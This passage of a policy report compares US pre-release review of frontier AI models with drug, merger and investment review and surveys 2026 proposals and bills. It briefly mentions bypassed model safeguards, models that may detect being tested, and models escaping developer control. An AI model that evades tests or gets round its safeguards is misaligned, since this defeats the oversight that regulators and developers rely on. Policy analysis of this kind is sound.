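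The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed under these tests. The two White House offices that made the request do not regulate OpenAI, and no threat is on record. But the Commerce Department had just shown what the government could do to a model, and Altman publicly complained about a limit that his company had accepted. Vullo allegedly aimed to weaken a group whose politics she opposed, whereas the stated concern about GPT-5.6 was hacking. OpenAI would therefore have to prove both that the request was coercive and that it was aimed at speech.

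OpenAI, which has the best claim, is also unlikely to sue, because it had its broad release after 13 days and needs officials' cooperation for its next model. A customer who went without the model for two weeks could sue instead. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who blamed officials for social media companies' decisions lacked standing, because they could not trace particular decisions to government pressure. No court has decided how *Bantam Books* or *Vullo* applies to a request to delay an AI model. The question may stay open because short delays tend to end before a judge can rule.

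### Where matters stood in December 2026

By December the White House had added new voluntary promises without replacing the framework. The one-page September accord, as Crowell & Moring describe it, commits the companies to policing themselves. It gives developers no published standard for the government's review.

On 3 December, administration officials met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported that the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are also to hire their own evaluators. The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord.

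The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, could recommend firmer rules. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers standards for advanced models, the dangers of excessive regulation, and whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The group has 120 days to report, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

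The incoming Congress may move sooner. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena the August framework without the president's signature, though the White House could resist by claiming executive privilege.

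## Review periods in other fields and the proposals for AI

Congress has made companies wait for government review before. US law sets time limits for reviewing drug trials, new medicines, large mergers and some foreign investments, and China requires public AI services to register. The people who wrote these rules had to decide how many days to allow and what happens when the deadline passes.

| Review | Legal limit | If officials do nothing | How a company can object | Usual length |
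|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trial | 30 days | The trial may start | Ask the agency to lift its hold; it has 30 days to reply | 30 days |
| US drug approval | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing | The drug stays off the market | Hearing, then a federal appeals court | 8 to 12 months for a novel drug |
| US merger | 30 days, and 30 more after the companies answer a second request | The merger may go ahead | Defend the merger in court, where officials must sue to stop it | 30 days, or around a year for a full investigation |
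| Foreign investment in the US | 45 days, then 45 more, then 15 for the president | The deal has no clearance | Sue over the procedure, but not the president's decision | Up to three months, longer for hard cases |
| China's registration of AI services | 30 working days for algorithms, none published for generative models | The service stays blocked | General administrative appeal or lawsuit | Reportedly several months for a generative model |
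| US review of AI models | 30 days of access before the partner stage | No law blocks the release | No special procedure | Unknown |

### Limits that end in permission

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The agency can do so if, for example, the trial would expose people to an unreasonable risk of injury. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it. The trial cannot start until the agency lifts the hold, however long that takes.

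Merger law puts more of the burden on officials. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. If officials make a "second request" for documents, the wait lasts until 30 days after both companies comply. The companies may then merge unless officials persuade a federal judge to stop them.

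Officials make a second request in only about one case in 50. The investigations that follow often take around a year, partly because companies need months to collect the documents. Many companies also promise not to merge until officials have had more time, so a review can run past even a firm legal limit when a company wants to stay on good terms with its regulator.

Permission by default suits an office with few staff, because harmless cases go ahead without anyone approving them. But an overloaded office may miss a harmful case. Officials can still sue to undo a merger, and doctors can stop a trial when patients fall ill. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a missed deadline would matter much more for its release.

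### Limits that end in a longer wait

A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. The law allows 180 days, but the agency works to longer targets it negotiated with the industry. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

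According to Amodei, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the whole regulatory pipeline. Trials take up most of that time, and officials' final decision takes a year or less. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that trials also account for most of the cost. A drug-style system for AI would therefore be expensive mainly because of the tests it required.

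More staff can shorten a review. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees and used the money to hire reviewers, and approval times fell by roughly half over the following years. Congress could fund CAISI in the same way.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It has 45 days for a first review and 45 for an investigation, with 15 more in extraordinary cases, and the president then has 15 days to decide. If time is running out, the committee often asks the companies to withdraw and refile, which restarts the clock. A company that needs clearance will usually agree, so a case can take longer than these limits suggest.

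Courts cannot review the president's decision to block a deal, but they can review how the government reached it. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. Security officials can evidently give reasons without revealing secrets, but Anthropic received no such reasons in the letter that took Fable 5 offline.

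China's system began with rules from 2022 that required companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion to register them within ten working days of launching a service. Officials then had 30 working days to issue a registration number. In 2023 China added security assessments for public generative AI services. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), regulators gradually turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values".

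Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that the United States could go the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese government controls political speech far more tightly. Still, the Chinese case shows how a registration scheme can change when officials can refuse to register a product and nobody can effectively challenge the refusal.

### Where the American AI review fits

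As written, Executive Order 14409 resembles the rule for drug trials, because officials get up to 30 days and no law stops the developer from going ahead afterwards. But the delay to GPT-5.6 looked more like drug approval, because OpenAI waited for officials to say they were satisfied and had no deadline after which it could assume they were.

The recall of Fable 5 also has a counterpart in drug law. If a drug already on sale poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once, but must make the decision personally and offer the company a speedy hearing. The Commerce Department offered Anthropic no comparable hearing. When the department lifted the controls, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The roundup also reports that the firm Legion LegalTech sued over the controls.

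### Where drug-style approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company tests as the regulator wants because it needs permission to sell, and the test results let the regulator make an informed decision. A company also has reason to behave well after one approval, because its future profits depend on getting the next one.

They find several similarities between AI and medicine. A few well-known companies build the leading models, at great expense, so a regulator would know whom to supervise. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could probably notice an undeclared project.

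But drug regulation also depends on conditions that AI meets less well:

- **A fixed product.** A molecule stays the same after approval. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product.
- **Known harms.** Doctors have decades of data on how drugs damage the liver. Nobody can list all the ways in which a general-purpose model might cause harm, let alone give each a probability. Carpenter and Ezell recall that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.
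- **Harmless failures.** A rejected drug sits on a shelf, and few people would want to steal it. A rejected model is still useful to a thief or a rival, and its developer can go on using it.
- **Enough inspectors.** US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI has nothing comparable.

Since the 2024 paper, testers have made progress on the second condition, at least for cyberattacks, where they can now count how often a model breaks into a simulated network. Testing for loss of control is much less settled, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested. A drug-style veto would therefore be easiest to defend for cyber risks, which are also the only risks the June order covers.

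Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The FDA started without a veto over most drugs. In 1906 Congress let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale; it added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Lighter rules for AI could similarly teach regulators what to test. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach is dangerous if the first serious accident is catastrophic.

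A promise to study a product after its release is also not enough. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. The same could happen under any AI scheme that allows a model's release on condition that its developer does more work afterwards.

### Compulsory vetting

Sexton wants developers to submit every frontier model for vetting, and the government to block the public release of any that fail. He argues that this would be fairer than the present system, in which a company's treatment may depend on its relations with the White House. Trusted defenders would get each model first. The evaluations would be as transparent as practical, and any decision to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible.

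These principles address most faults of the informal process, but Sexton's memo omits the details that matter most in other fields: how many days the testers would have, what would happen when their time ran out, and where a developer could appeal.

A Senate bill from December 2024 came closer to answering the second of these. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) reports that the bill gave officials 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", which puts the burden on officials to justify a refusal. But 90 days is longer than any delay the government caused in 2026, and longer than most models stay at the top of Epoch AI's index.

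Sexton considers two possible testers, CAISI and government-licensed private auditors known as independent verification organisations. CAISI could easily use classified information, but giving it the decision would concentrate power in the executive branch. The private auditors would be more independent of the White House but less independent of the companies, which would pay them. Either way, he wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, several times its present budget.

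### Anthropic's power to block

Amodei argues that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, just as an aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. In the same essay, he complains that drug regulators are too slow.

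Anthropic published its proposed framework in June. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had made its own proposal eight days earlier. In OpenAI's version, the outside evaluator cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

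By the autumn, Anthropic had turned its framework into a draft bill with a much narrower power to block. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes three limits:

1. The danger must be foreseeable and close at hand, and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt.
2. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay, is not on this list.
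3. Only the Commerce Department can act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Under the third limit, as in merger law, the government would have to prove its case before a judge, which answers the complaint that developers have no appeal. Other agencies could not suspend a model, and the Commerce Department could apparently no longer do so by letter.

The draft would probably have protected Anthropic in June. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do what Fable 5 did after someone bypassed its safeguards, so a judge would have had little reason to find that Fable 5 posed a billion-dollar risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the proposal, though that does not make it wrong. The damage threshold is also high. A model likely to cause $900 million in damage and no deaths would stay on sale, and Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading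 companies had recently disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not affect the evaluator's independence, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. A conflict of interest could remain, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again may be reluctant to report a client.

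### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject the comparison with drugs and argue that AI developers are more like banks, because safety depends on continuous monitoring, security and how the company uses its models internally. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after the drug leaves the factory, but a bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank makes a mistake, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

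Their illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. Spending is easier to check than a model's properties and changes more slowly. A threshold based on training compute would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at writing code. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be even worse, because a developer could avoid the rule by not looking for those abilities.

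This approach would fix one fault in the current review, because a company could tell from its own accounts whether the rules applied to it. It would also cover internal deployment, which a review before release can easily miss. However, it would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also deliberately take no position on what the covered companies should have to do.

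The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would fill that gap with audits. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, who would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). At least every six months, the auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The audits would cover internal use as well as released models.

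The bill has no waiting period. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or at release, but does not need anyone's approval. Large developers must also register each year, but the registration clause, unlike China's rules, gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete and truthful filing.

The government could still stop a model. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The secretary could then suspend use of the model, even inside the company. Sexton objects that this keeps the decision with political officials and would not require anyone to decide before release whether the model was safe enough.

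Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because auditors, unlike technical standards written into law, can adapt as the technology changes. The bill's success would depend on who licensed and supervised the auditors, and the title of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* suggests that this oversight could be weak. If that office had too few staff, a lenient auditor might keep its licence for years.

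### Voluntary testing without power to delay

Loesel would keep testing voluntary. Developers would share models with major new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, and the government would use the time to warn the people at risk. He argues that once officials can hold up a company's revenue, they can demand concessions. They might first demand a safeguard against hacking and later demand changes to a model's answers about federal policy.

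Loesel wrote this in early May, when a voluntary scheme seemed the obvious way to avoid licensing. The June order set up a similar scheme. Anthropic had taken part in the testing, but ten days after the order, officials used a different law to suspend its model. A voluntary scheme can prevent informal licensing only if officials have no other easy way to stop a release. Loesel's proposal would therefore need something like the clause in Anthropic's draft that limits who may suspend a model. That would require legislation, which he hoped to avoid.

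His proposal also includes no way to deal with a developer that declines to take part, or that learns of a serious flaw and releases the model anyway.

### One flaw under three rules

Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and testers start work the same day. On day 20 they find a way round its safeguards that would let ordinary criminals break into hospital networks. The developer needs 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was offline, to fix this and have the repair tested. The repaired version is ready on day 39.

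| Rule | First public release | Public access to the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day limit, officials cannot object | Day 30 | 9 days |
| 30-day limit, officials can impose a hold | Day 39 at the earliest | None |
| Open-ended approval | Day 39 at the earliest | None |
| Company audit, with an emergency order on day 23 | Day 0 | 23 days |
| Company audit, without an order | Day 0 | 39 days |

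If the government has a 30-day limit and no power to object, the developer decides whether to wait longer. A careful company would wait until day 39, but one afraid of losing customers could lawfully release the model on day 30 and repair it later. If it published the weights, some copies would never be repaired.

A power to impose a hold removes this danger, as long as officials also face a deadline after the repair. Under a rule like the one for mergers, the developer would submit its repair on day 39, and officials would have until day 69 to go to court or let the release proceed. Under open-ended approval, officials have no deadline, so the developer might get an answer on day 40 or day 140.

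The audit performs worst here because the model is already public when the auditor finds the flaw. The auditor has until day 23 to refer it, and the table assumes that the secretary then acts at once. If the flaw is serious but does not pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary cannot issue an order.

But most models probably won't have such a flaw. For a harmless model, the audit causes no delay, the 30-day limit causes a delay of at most 30 days, and open-ended approval causes a delay of unpredictable length.

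An earlier start would improve the result under every rule. If testers had begun 40 days before the model was finished, and the flaw was already present, they would have found it on day −20. The developer would have repaired it by day −1 and could have released a safe model on day 0. An auditor who already works inside the company is better placed to start that early than officials who ask for a nearly finished model.

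### The bills before Congress in December 2026

No law requiring approval before release had passed by the beginning of December. The FRONTIER Act was the most developed of the broad safety bills, but Obernolte and Trahan no longer agreed on its text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

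The bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that its two sponsors released in June and then split into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills from the package had cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined vote in December.

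Other bills would give the government more power over releases:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
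- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency existed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both this bill and the previous one.

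Anthropic had shared its draft with members of Congress but had not published it. In July, the White House had instead considered an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

The states' experience suggests that milder proposals are more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The paper covers legislation up to June 2026, before the summer's break-ins and the midterm elections. Any federal bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
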